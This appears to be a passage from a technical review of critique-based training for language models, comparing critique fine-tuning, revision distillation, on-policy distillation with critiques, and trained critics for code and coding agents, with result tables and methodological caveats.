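A direct test would start from one set of problems, one set of wrong solutions and one teacher. The teacher would write each critique in two parts, first the criticism and then the corrected solution. Four copies of the same student would then learn from different combinations:

| Input | Target | Prediction if criticism teaches | Prediction if the solution teaches |
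|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and wrong solution | Criticism and corrected solution | large gain | large gain |
| Problem and wrong solution | Criticism only | large gain | little gain |
| Problem and wrong solution | Corrected solution only | little gain | large gain |
| Problem only | The same corrected solution | little gain | large gain |

The last two rows have the same target, so any difference between them would show the effect of the draft in the input. If a draft makes training gentler, the third student should beat the fourth.

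For a fair comparison, every student would train on the same number of tokens, with a learning rate tuned for its own kind of text. The corrected solutions would end in the format that the tests require. The researchers would choose checkpoints using problems unrelated to the tests and repeat each run several times. They would also test all four students at locating errors, to see whether those that solve more problems have also become better critics.

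Removing the solution from the criticism is the hard part. In the algebra example, "the solution should have added 6 on the right" reveals the next line. A stricter version would include only the fact that step 3 treats the two sides differently. Some errors can't be usefully described without revealing the correction, and the researchers would have to drop those problems for all four students.

The test should also use only wrong solutions, because a critique of a correct solution mostly confirms what is already in the input. GPT-4o accepted over half of the answers in the original experiment, and critiques that accept an answer may teach something different from those that reject one. The Capital One team varied this proportion for its own method and found that students did worse with only rejected answers (36.8) than with only accepted ones (38.6), and best with an even mixture (39.9).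 This is some evidence against the idea that the gains come from diagnosing errors, although the teacher's corrections may have been less accurate on the problems that students got wrong.

At 8 GPU hours per run, training each of the four students five times with the original recipe would take 160 GPU hours, about a seventh of what SimpleRL used to train one model.

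## Where the gains in problem solving shrink, and why

Critique fine-tuning improves problem solving most in base models whose measured scores understate what they can do. The gains shrink when researchers test the base model more carefully, and training on the original GPT-4o critiques makes a reasoning model worse. Several newer methods use critiques to revise solutions, then train the student on the revised solutions. These methods usually beat ordinary distillation, but only one of the studies compares its method with critique fine-tuning.

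### Six hundred critiques of one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues used critique fine-tuning to train students on 600 critiques of solutions to a single problem, the one about wind pressure on a sail. They saved the first checkpoint after ten updates of 512 critiques each, by which point a student had gone through the whole set more than eight times. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva-Math, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and the AIME of 2024 and 2025.

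| Student | Untrained | 600 solutions to the same problem | 40,900 solutions to many problems | Reinforcement learning on the same problem | 600 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

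Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 14.9 points by this measure. But the untrained model scored 32.2 in a more careful evaluation by another team, which the paper also cites, and this reduces the gain to 10.0 points. Minerva-Math alone accounts for almost 4 of those points. On the 60 AIME problems, the trained model solved an average of 10.0, about one more than the 8.8 the untrained model solved in the more careful evaluation.

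The prompt may explain why the untrained model scored so low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen's official chat template makes its base models much worse at mathematics. Almost any training can then raise the score by adapting the model to the prompt.

The solution baselines are weak too. The 600 solutions came from the same seven teachers as the critiques, but they all answer the same question, so the student practised responding to only one input, while the critiques respond to many different solutions. Even training on 40,900 solutions to many problems left the 7B student below its careful baseline.

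Reinforcement learning on the sail problem is a stronger comparison. The critique-trained 7B model scores 2 points higher, but only because of Minerva-Math. On the other five benchmarks, the two models average 42.5 and 42.6. Critique training took 5 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took more than 120, but the 5 hours again exclude writing the critiques.

The sail problem was also the best of the four tried. Critiques of the other three gave averages of 36.3 to 38.7, 4.1 to 6.5 points above the careful baseline. Combining all four sets of critiques gave 40.1, so a wider range of mathematics didn't help. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4.2 points, but there was no careful baseline for comparison.

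### New skill or existing skill

The sail problem involves proportions and a cube root. It can't teach the geometry or number theory that olympiad problems require, so most of the mathematics the student models went on to use must have come from earlier training. Training on the sail problem may have taught them a general habit, such as checking each step, or it may just have made them better at finishing a solution in the expected form.

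Tests on logic questions suggest that the effect is very general. Wang, Nie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of one question at a time and tested it on three kinds of task. On questions about ambiguous references, the untrained model scored 5.0%. Training on critiques of one such question raised this to 24.2%, but training on critiques of a question about time arithmetic raised it to 28.3%. If the critiques had taught the student to resolve ambiguous references, the related question should have helped more. The student also may not have needed flawless mathematics to benefit, since the training example printed in the paper marks a wrong cube root as correct.

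Training can produce large gains even when it contains no information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. The 600 critiques raised it by 17.8 points over the team's own baseline and by 12.1 over the careful baseline. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

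One explanation is that Qwen's original training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards lead the model to recall memorized answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account, partly because the problems it used for training don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't show whether the test problems were in Qwen's training data. The review considers the question open and reports gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

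*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a cleaner example of training that draws out an existing ability. It replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a problem and show its reasoning. With that instruction, a model can still produce mathematical behaviour it has already learned, and random updates sometimes make that behaviour easier to use.

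This doesn't prove that critique fine-tuning works in the same way, and Llama's 4.2-point gain is some evidence against it, since random rewards didn't help Llama. But a large gain on a Qwen model alone can't show that the model learned anything from the critiques. A useful control, which Wang, Nie and colleagues didn't include, would train the same student on 600 critiques with random verdicts and mismatched comments.

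### Making a model more critical without training it

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that models can have an error-correcting ability that they rarely use. The researchers planted a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning of four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and let each model continue. On grade-school problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 usually carried the error through to the end of their reasoning. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning was wrong but their final answer was right.

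The models rarely gave a correct final answer after their own reasoning reached a wrong result. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning did so on 17.5% of ordinary GSM8K problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases.

Phan and colleagues then looked for this ability in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. For 1,000 questions, they compared the activations when a model gave a right answer after a planted error with those when it gave a right answer after sound reasoning. The average difference is the critique vector, v. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

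h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less critical, without changing its weights. Setting α to 1 raised accuracy at finding errors in flawed ProcessBench solutions by about 5 points. On GSM8K problems with a planted error, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90%, while setting α to −1 lowered it to just over 50%.

Steering helped much less on ordinary problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, it added four correct answers out of 240 across the four models, which could be luck. On MATH-500, scores changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points. The team suggests that the vector mostly captures arithmetic checking, while AIME failures come from missing knowledge. Steering also applies at every step, so it can make a model revise correct work.

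A student that finds more errors after critique training may therefore be using an ability it already had. The experiment also weakens the idea that a more critical model will solve many more hard problems, although it tested reasoning models, and the original critique fine-tuning used base models.

### Critique training for reasoning models

Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results on models already strong at reasoning. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* gives a fuller comparison, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each version attempted all 30 AIME 2024 problems 16 times, for 480 attempts. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

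| Training text | Accuracy per attempt | Correct attempts, of 480 | Problems solved at least once, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 267 | 25 |
| Original GPT-4o critiques | 44.8% | 215 | 24 |
| The student's own solutions | 57.9% | 278 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 59.2% | 284 | 26 |
| The student's own critiques | 60.2% | 289 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 60.2% | 289 | 27 |

Training on the original critiques lowered the student's score by about three problems per run through the exam. The critiques are short, whereas this model depends on a long chain of thought, so the training probably taught it to reason less. Short solutions might have had the same effect, but the study doesn't test them.

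Training on long critiques from DeepSeek-R1 avoids the damage, but it hardly beats training on R1's solutions. The difference is five attempts out of 480, or about a third of a problem per run. With 16 attempts per problem, the scores are 90.0% and 86.7%, a difference of one problem.

The student's own critiques did as well per attempt as R1's. The student made them by answering problems with known answers and then critiquing each of its answers. The team kept only critiques with a correct result, which for a wrong answer meant finding the mistake and giving the right answer. The student therefore also learned from correct work on problems that it had failed at first. The natural control is the student's own solutions, but these probably covered fewer such problems, so this comparison again does not separate the effect of critique from the effect of correct mathematics.

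Training the 7B model on its own critiques raised its average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and the science questions in GPQA Diamond from 58.5 to 61.7, while training it on its own solutions raised the average to 59.1. The team used these same tests to choose the mixture of critiques that scored 61.7, but even the worst of the seven mixtures it tried scored 60.2. The 14B model gained 1.7 points and the 1.5B model only 0.5.

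The 7B student also became a better critic. In one test, it had to correct solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had solved 7 of the 30 AIME problems. Before training, it corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After training on its own critiques, it corrected four and made one wrong, which left ten correct. It could solve about 18 of these problems on its own, so seeing a flawed solution still hurt its performance.

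Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's four-test average further, to 65.1. This stage relied on a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, to score how truthful, specific and useful the student's reflections were, whereas the self-critique stage needed only known answers to filter the student's own critiques.

### Learning from revised solutions

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* has the student read critiques during training instead of writing them. The student first answers a problem, then the teacher critiques that answer and writes a better one. The student learns to write the better answer when given the problem, its own answer and the critique. At test time it is given only the problem.

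The Capital One team behind this method argues that learning to write critiques causes format drift, in which the student gradually stops responding in the form a user asked for. Its main evidence is that critique fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval accuracy by 21 points. The team's own method lowered it by less than a point. Critique fine-tuning affected other skills less. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and rose from 59.7% to 60.3% on HumanEval's programming tasks.

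The team's claim that this problem is fundamental to training on critiques is based on one student model trained on the original GPT-4o data. Adding ordinary instructions and answers to the training data might prevent the problem, but the paper doesn't test that.

The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when the same teacher supplied the training text. The last row uses AIME 2024 in place of GSM8K.

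| Student | Teacher | Solutions | Critiques | Revisions after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 43.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| S1.1-3B | S1.1-32B | 41.7 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | S1.1-32B | – | 42.2 | 49.0 |

The paper reports an average of 46.9 for critiques in the last row, but the five scores there average 42.2. Revisions lead in every comparison, and their leads over critiques are larger than most differences between critiques and solutions in earlier studies. Small tests still contribute a lot to these leads. For the Llama student, six more correct answers on the 40 AMC23 questions account for 3.0 points of the 5.4-point lead.

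Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.9 with the original GPT-4o critiques, almost the same as with revisions by S1.1-32B. It reached 50.4 with revisions by Claude Sonnet 3.7, but that lead over GPT-4o's critiques comes from only three questions on AMC23 and AIME. Learning from revisions seems to add little where the original method already works well.

The team also trained a student on the same revised answers without the critiques in its input. They report that this lowered accuracy on AMC23 by up to 114%, but accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure probably means that accuracy with critiques was 2.14 times the accuracy without them, or 15 correct answers against 7.

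It's less clear why critiques help in training when the student never sees one at test time. The critiques reduced the size of the training gradients by 27%, so the revised answers were probably easier for the student to predict. This fits the idea that some forms of training disturb existing skills less. The trained Llama model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems also averaged 2,110 words, up from 477. Without sampling, it solved five of the 30 problems, up from one, and some of that gain may come from the extra reasoning.

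### Learning to critique and then revise

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, trained reasoning models to write a critique and a revised solution together. The teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, solved a problem and then critiqued the solution after being told whether its answer was right. If it was wrong, the teacher tried again, and the team kept the example only if the new answer was correct. The training set had 1,730 examples, including ordinary solutions to preserve the student's ability to answer directly.

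At test time, the student critiques and revises its own answer until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit, which was three rounds for the 7B model and one for the 32B model. In the table, plain distillation means training on ordinary solutions to the same problems. The averages cover AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA.

| Student | Untrained | Plain distillation | Double-Checker with self-critique |
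|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.1 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 75.4 |

Almost all of the 7B model's gain on AIME 2024 came from revising at test time. Its first answers scored 57.3%, against 57.1% for plain distillation, a difference of one attempt in 480. One round of self-critique raised the score to 62.7%, and further rounds raised it to about 66.5%. The 32B model gained more on its first answers, which scored 77.7% against 74.6% for plain distillation, or about one more problem out of 30.

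The extra rounds nearly doubled the 7B model's output on AIME, from 13,500 to 24,900 tokens per problem. Xu, Chen and colleagues also had the untrained model revise its answers, which raised its average to 53.7. They didn't give the model trained by plain distillation the same extra rounds, so the comparison overstates what the critique data contributed.

GPQA accounts for half of the 7B model's 8-point lead over plain distillation, but the baseline score on that test looks unreliable. The untrained model scored 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, the same model scored 47.1% on GPQA Diamond, higher than Double-Checker's 44.4%. When Xu, Chen and colleagues tested Double-Checker on GPQA, they always chose the most probable next token. Phan and colleagues found that this setting can cause reasoning models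 to get stuck repeating themselves on hard tasks, so some of the gain may come from finishing answers more often.

### Critiques in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher scores every token of it. The credit for a token is

log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student),

with both probabilities conditioned on the text so far. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely.

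*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) shows that a teacher can fail to continue a student's flawed solution correctly even when it can usually solve the problem itself. A 4-billion-parameter teacher was 82% accurate when it started from the problem alone, but 29% accurate when it continued from near the end of the student's solution. By then, half of its wrong answers matched the student's. Yet when asked to list errors, it was right about 73% to 81% of the time, even where it could rarely continue correctly. These last figures are approximate because a reasoning model judged the errors the teacher listed.

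The proposed method, CriticOPD, uses this difference. The teacher sees the known answer and lists the errors in the student's wrong solution. The student keeps its solution through the paragraph containing the last listed error, reads the critique and writes a new ending. The teacher scores that ending with the critique in view, and the student learns to produce it without seeing the critique.

Suppose the student gives the word "Wait" a probability of 0.02 after an error. A teacher without the critique might give it 0.03, for a credit of log(0.03/0.02) = 0.41. If the critique raises the teacher's probability to 0.30, the credit becomes 2.71. In a test at 132 such points, the teacher scored a correction higher than a continued error by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it.

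The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over three training runs.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 34.1 |
| Teacher's solutions | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8 | 50.1 |
| On-policy distillation with critiques | 38.9 | 54.7 |

Critiques add 4 to 5 points, and the repeated runs make it unlikely that this gain is due to chance. On AIME 2024, the larger student gains 1.8 problems out of 30. However, the baselines do not include critique fine-tuning.

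In the ablations, about two thirds of the improvement didn't require the critique's specific comments. The 1.7B student still averaged 53.1 when generic feedback replaced the critique and answer, although the critique probably still determined where the rewrite began. Giving the student the known answer without a critique lowered its average to 48.7, below ordinary on-policy distillation, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them.

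*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026) applies critiques to self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The teacher copy usually sees a reference solution and scores the student's tokens. The researchers found that these scores barely changed at the student's errors. When the teacher was given a critique instead, the scores changed sharply at the errors and shifted towards words such as "Wait" and "But". Quoting the incorrect sentence in the critique mainly helped locate the error, and explaining the error mainly helped shift the scores towards a correction.

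The researchers then trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They tested it on 300 puzzles with more people.

| Training | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO and critiques by GPT-5-mini | 56.4% |
| GRPO and scoring with a reference solution | 56.7% |
| GRPO, reference scoring and critiques by GPT-5-mini | 60.6% |
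| GRPO, reference scoring and the student's own critiques | 59.3% |

Critiques by GPT-5-mini added 5.5 points to GRPO, but scoring with a reference solution added just as much. If those scores carry almost no information about errors, this surprising result suggests that a signal can help training without locating mistakes. Adding critiques to reference scoring gained another 3.9 points, or about 12 puzzles. The student's own critiques achieved most of that gain, but every critic saw a correct solution, and this study also has no critique fine-tuning baseline.

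### Which method suits which student

Training a model to write critiques makes most sense for a base model that has few other skills to lose, especially when the teacher provides only text and the training budget is small. For a model that already follows instructions well, learning from revisions is safer. Preparing the revision data takes more work, because the teacher writes both a critique and a new solution. The Capital One team estimates that generating the data takes about 40 GPU hours and training takes 8.

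Reasoning models need long critiques that match the way they already work. They can write these critiques themselves if known answers are available, but the gains are small and almost disappear at 1.5 billion parameters. Double-Checker is better suited to uses that allow a longer wait for each answer.

CriticOPD suits small students, but it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Even with the extra critiques and rewrites, it used 42% as much total computation as ordinary on-policy distillation because it reached its best checkpoint sooner. The self-distillation method can use a closed model as the critic because the student does its own scoring. Both methods require problems with known answers or solutions.

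The choice also depends on whether the student will have to check other models' work. Critique-Guided Distillation and CriticOPD train it only to write solutions, so a developer who also wants a critic would still need to train it to write critiques.

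## Critics for code, where programs can be run

Tests can label code with little effort and without relying on a model's judgement, but they label only whole programs and can miss bugs. Critics trained using tests can improve other models' programs. A critic distilled from Claude Opus 4.6 also helps coding agents, but only about 30% as much as Opus itself does. Training models to judge programs has improved their own programming by a point or two, and only when mixed with training to write programs.

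### A bug that the tests miss

Suppose the task is to return the length of the longest run of equal characters in a string. A solver writes this Python function:

```python
def longest_run(s):
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] == s[i-1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

The function passes the task's three tests, returning 3 for "aabbbcd", 1 for "abc" and 3 for "aaab". But it updates `best` only when a different character ends a run, so it returns 1 instead of 3 for "abbb". A good critique would explain that the function never counts a run at the end of the string, and that the last line should return `max(best, run)`.

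It's hard to say which line is wrong, because the bug is a missing comparison. One programmer might fix the last line, while another might update `best` inside the loop. Finding the first wrong step, the task ProcessBench sets in mathematics, would have no single right answer here.

Adding "abbb" as a fourth test would expose the bug but not locate it. A common formula for locating bugs, the Ochiai score, ranks each line by how many failing and passing tests execute it:

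score = f / √(F × (f + p)).

F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line. The line `run += 1` is correct but gets the highest suspicion score, 1/√(1 × 3) = 0.58, because the passing test "abc" doesn't reach it. All four tests execute every other line in the body, so those lines each score 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5.

A "step" can also be larger than a line, such as a whole function or one action by a coding agent, like opening a file or running a command. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) found that critics need to know which unit they are judging. GPT-5.6 Terra read 150 correct functions from larger scientific programs eight times each. When the prompt opened with the whole scientific problem, the model objected to 68.7% of the functions at least once, sometimes because one function didn't solve the whole problem.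 When the prompt named the function as the thing to check, that share fell to 36.0%, but the share of faulty functions it flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

### How tests mislabel programs

Incomplete tests accept many wrong programs. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) collected 488 failing programs written by three open models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 212 passed every public test and failed only hidden ones. The public tests gave a usable location for the bug in only 44 of the 488.

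Jha then used a larger set of tests to locate a suspicious passage in 177 programs. For each program, the model made 16 attempts at rewriting the passage and 16 at starting again without seeing the failed program. Starting again solved 40 tasks that rewriting didn't, while rewriting solved only three that starting again didn't. In almost half of the rewrites, the model reproduced the deleted lines exactly. The experiment shows that any trial of critique and revision for code needs a fresh attempt as a control. It isn't evidence that critiques are useless, because the model received no written critique.

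Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, which agents resolve by editing the project's code. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of these tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. OpenAI found serious defects in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

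*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), another review, reports that the best score had reached 97.0% by September 2026. The leading system therefore failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the defective ones. It may have seen some of the solutions in training, since every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact wording of some tasks.

### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

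*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code without using tests as labels. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This gave the team the location and an explanation of each bug, which tests don't provide.

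The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict their ratings. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, was then trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This wasn't distillation, because no stronger model wrote critiques for CriticGPT to copy.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors could run the code and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

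CriticGPT also listed bugs that didn't exist, and critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited its critiques listed fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

Critics did much worse in an automatic evaluation when McAleese and colleagues trained them only on unaltered code, without inserted bugs. Contractors agreed with one another less often on that code, so the researchers suspect that the contractors' ratings were less reliable without a known bug to look for. The main limitations are that the programs were short and that inserted bugs differ from the ones models make.

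### How well current models find hidden bugs

Several benchmarks now test models as judges of code. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) uses coding tasks, and CodeCriticBench (2025) covers both programs and answers to questions about code. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) introduces AXIOM, which rates a program by how much work it would need before anyone could use it. By that standard, `longest_run` would rate much better than a program that needs rewriting, although both fail a complete set of tests.

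Dong's study from November 2026 gives more recent scores on a harder version of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, along with 150 that passed both. Models not specially trained as critics read each programming task, its visible tests and the program. The table shows how often at least one reading reported a problem serious enough to block the program.

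| Critic | Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| A stronger model from Haiku's developer | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Three model families combined | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged only 10.7% of the faulty programs. More readings found more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

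The very low score in the third row is largely due to how that model rated the severity of the problems it found. When Dong counted every problem the model mentioned, however minor, it flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones. By that count, it caught more faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did (34.5%), but raised more false alarms. A critic's score on code can therefore depend heavily on how serious a problem must be to count.

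Some of the misses may be due to unclear task descriptions rather than the critics. All three model families missed 57 of the faulty programs in every reading. Two models reviewed these cases and agreed that in 44 of them the task description didn't determine the right output. In the example, `longest_run` has a similar problem with an empty string. It returns 1 where a hidden test might expect 0, but the task doesn't specify whether the string can be empty.

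### Rewarding critiques that lead to working programs

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic by rewarding advice that led to programs that passed the tests. Their method, CTRL, starts with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, as both the critic and the solver, and trains only the critic. The training data come from 18,820 competitive programming problems.

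Training starts with imitation. The team runs each program and turns the result into a hint for the model that will write the critique:

- If the program passes, the hint asks for brief positive feedback.
- If it fails every test, the hint suggests starting again.
- If it fails some tests, the hint gives the error message and the details of a failed test.

The model writes a critique while seeing the hint, and the critic then learns to produce that critique without it. The teacher is therefore the same model with extra information, much as in SCRIT, where that information is a reference solution.

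The critic is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several critiques of each program, and the solver revises the program once with each critique. A critique gets a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The team used GRPO because training a second network to predict the reward proved unstable.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems. After training, the critic receives no test results.

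| Feedback to the solver | Repaired | Spoiled | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9 |
| Test results only | 2.4 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Untrained critic | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Critic after imitation | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 4.9 | 2.1 | 10.7 |

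Imitation raised the critic's average F1 for judging whether programs pass or fail from 61.2 to 68.6, but following its advice broke more than a third of the programs that had been correct. Reinforcement learning cut that share to about a tenth while raising F1 only to 69.1, so most of the improvement would not have shown up in a score for verdicts alone.

The finished critic helped the solver as much as its teacher did, even though the teacher could see test results. This is the clearest case in code of a student matching a better-informed teacher. But both critics are the same model, so the result doesn't show that a small student can match a much larger teacher.

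Increasing critique and revision to five rounds raised the solver's score to 16.2%. With GPT-4o as the critic, the score after five rounds was only 12.5%, partly because its advice repeatedly led the solver to break correct programs.

Results were mixed when the stronger GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs. On CodeContests, one round with the CTRL critic raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 23.0%, and five rounds raised it to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the CTRL critic raised the score from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained Qwen critic raised it to 35.4%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the CTRL critic led the untrained one by 0.7 points.

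The gains may come partly from getting the solver to start again. Programs revised with the CTRL critic's advice had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31, compared with 0.48 after self-critique. Jha's results suggest a fresh start often beats a small edit. Xie and colleagues didn't compare critiques with the same number of fresh attempts. As in mathematics, the reward doesn't discourage answer leakage.

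Qwen's programs passed more tests after revision with the CTRL critic, but more of them also ran out of time. On LiveCodeBench, the share that timed out rose from 10.5% before revision to 16.6% after.

### Distilling a critic for coding agents

A coding agent may take more than a hundred actions on one task, so a critic can advise it while it works. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, distilled such a critic from Claude Opus 4.6. Two open agents attempted 500 tasks that were not in SWE-bench but came from the same software projects, and Opus commented after every five actions.

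In each comment, Opus checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misreading the task, then gives one or two sentences of advice. Opus is told in the prompt not to write commands or suggest code changes. Attempts by one agent, CWM-32B, produced 4,532 training examples, and the other agent's attempts produced a similar number. The team removed badly formatted comments but didn't check whether the advice was right or whether the agent went on to solve the task.

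The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on these comments. They then trained the 4B critic further by having it write ten comments at a time and teaching it to prefer the one Opus judged best over the one Opus judged worst. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that six agents resolved with different critics.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | Distilled 8B | Distilled 4B with preference training | Opus 4.6 |
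|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 14.8 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 35.8 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.4 | 34.8 | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 28.2 | – |

Both distilled critics helped every agent, including agents whose work they hadn't seen in training. For GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic made results worse and the distilled ones made them much better, so the benefit there came from training.

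Some of the gains probably come from getting agents to finish. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36.0% of its runs. The untrained critic raised this to 70.4% and the distilled 8B critic to 83.4%. After 100 of the 150 allowed actions, every critic's prompt included a reminder to recommend submitting, which a critic can do without understanding the bug.

The agents are also weak by current standards, since the best system reached 97.0% in September 2026. The study doesn't show whether a critic this small could help a system that already solves nearly every task.

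The students remain well behind their teacher, Opus. On the two Qwen agents, the 8B critic produced 28% and 29% of the improvement that Opus did. When a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged 132 critiques, it rated 67% of the teacher's advice as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the advice from a student that had not yet had preference training. Another 53% of the student's advice pointed in the right direction but was too vague. The student agreed with Opus fairly well about which errors had occurred (F1 of 0.74), so its main weakness was in saying what to do next.

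When the student and Opus disagreed about an error, the study didn't check which was right, so it can't show whether the student caught errors that Opus missed. But the students are much cheaper. With the 8B critic, the two Qwen agents cost $0.03 to $0.04 per task in total, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus.

### General advice or detailed advice

Gandhi and colleagues also let Opus give detailed advice, including commands and code. With Opus itself as the critic, Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the tasks with detailed advice and 26.8% with general advice.

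The agents often copied from the critic. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final code change came directly from the critic, compared with one task when the advice was general. The higher score therefore partly measures how well Opus programs, as with answer leakage in mathematics. Copying can also lead the agent astray. In one task, Opus suggested two possible fixes, and the agent chose the wrong one and wrote 46 lines of code around it.

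The team preferred general advice for training because an 8B student probably can't write reliable fixes for agents several times its size. Students trained on general advice did slightly better, with 13.8% against 12.6% on one Qwen agent (six more tasks out of 500) and 25.2% against 24.6% on the other (three more). The general prompt also seems to have produced more usable training examples (4,532 against 3,135 from CWM-32B's attempts), so the type of advice may not explain this small lead.

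The trained critic sometimes gives specific directions instead of general advice. In one published example, it directs the agent to a particular file and line number, although its prompt forbids suggesting where to look.

### Notes that rescue tasks and notes that spoil them

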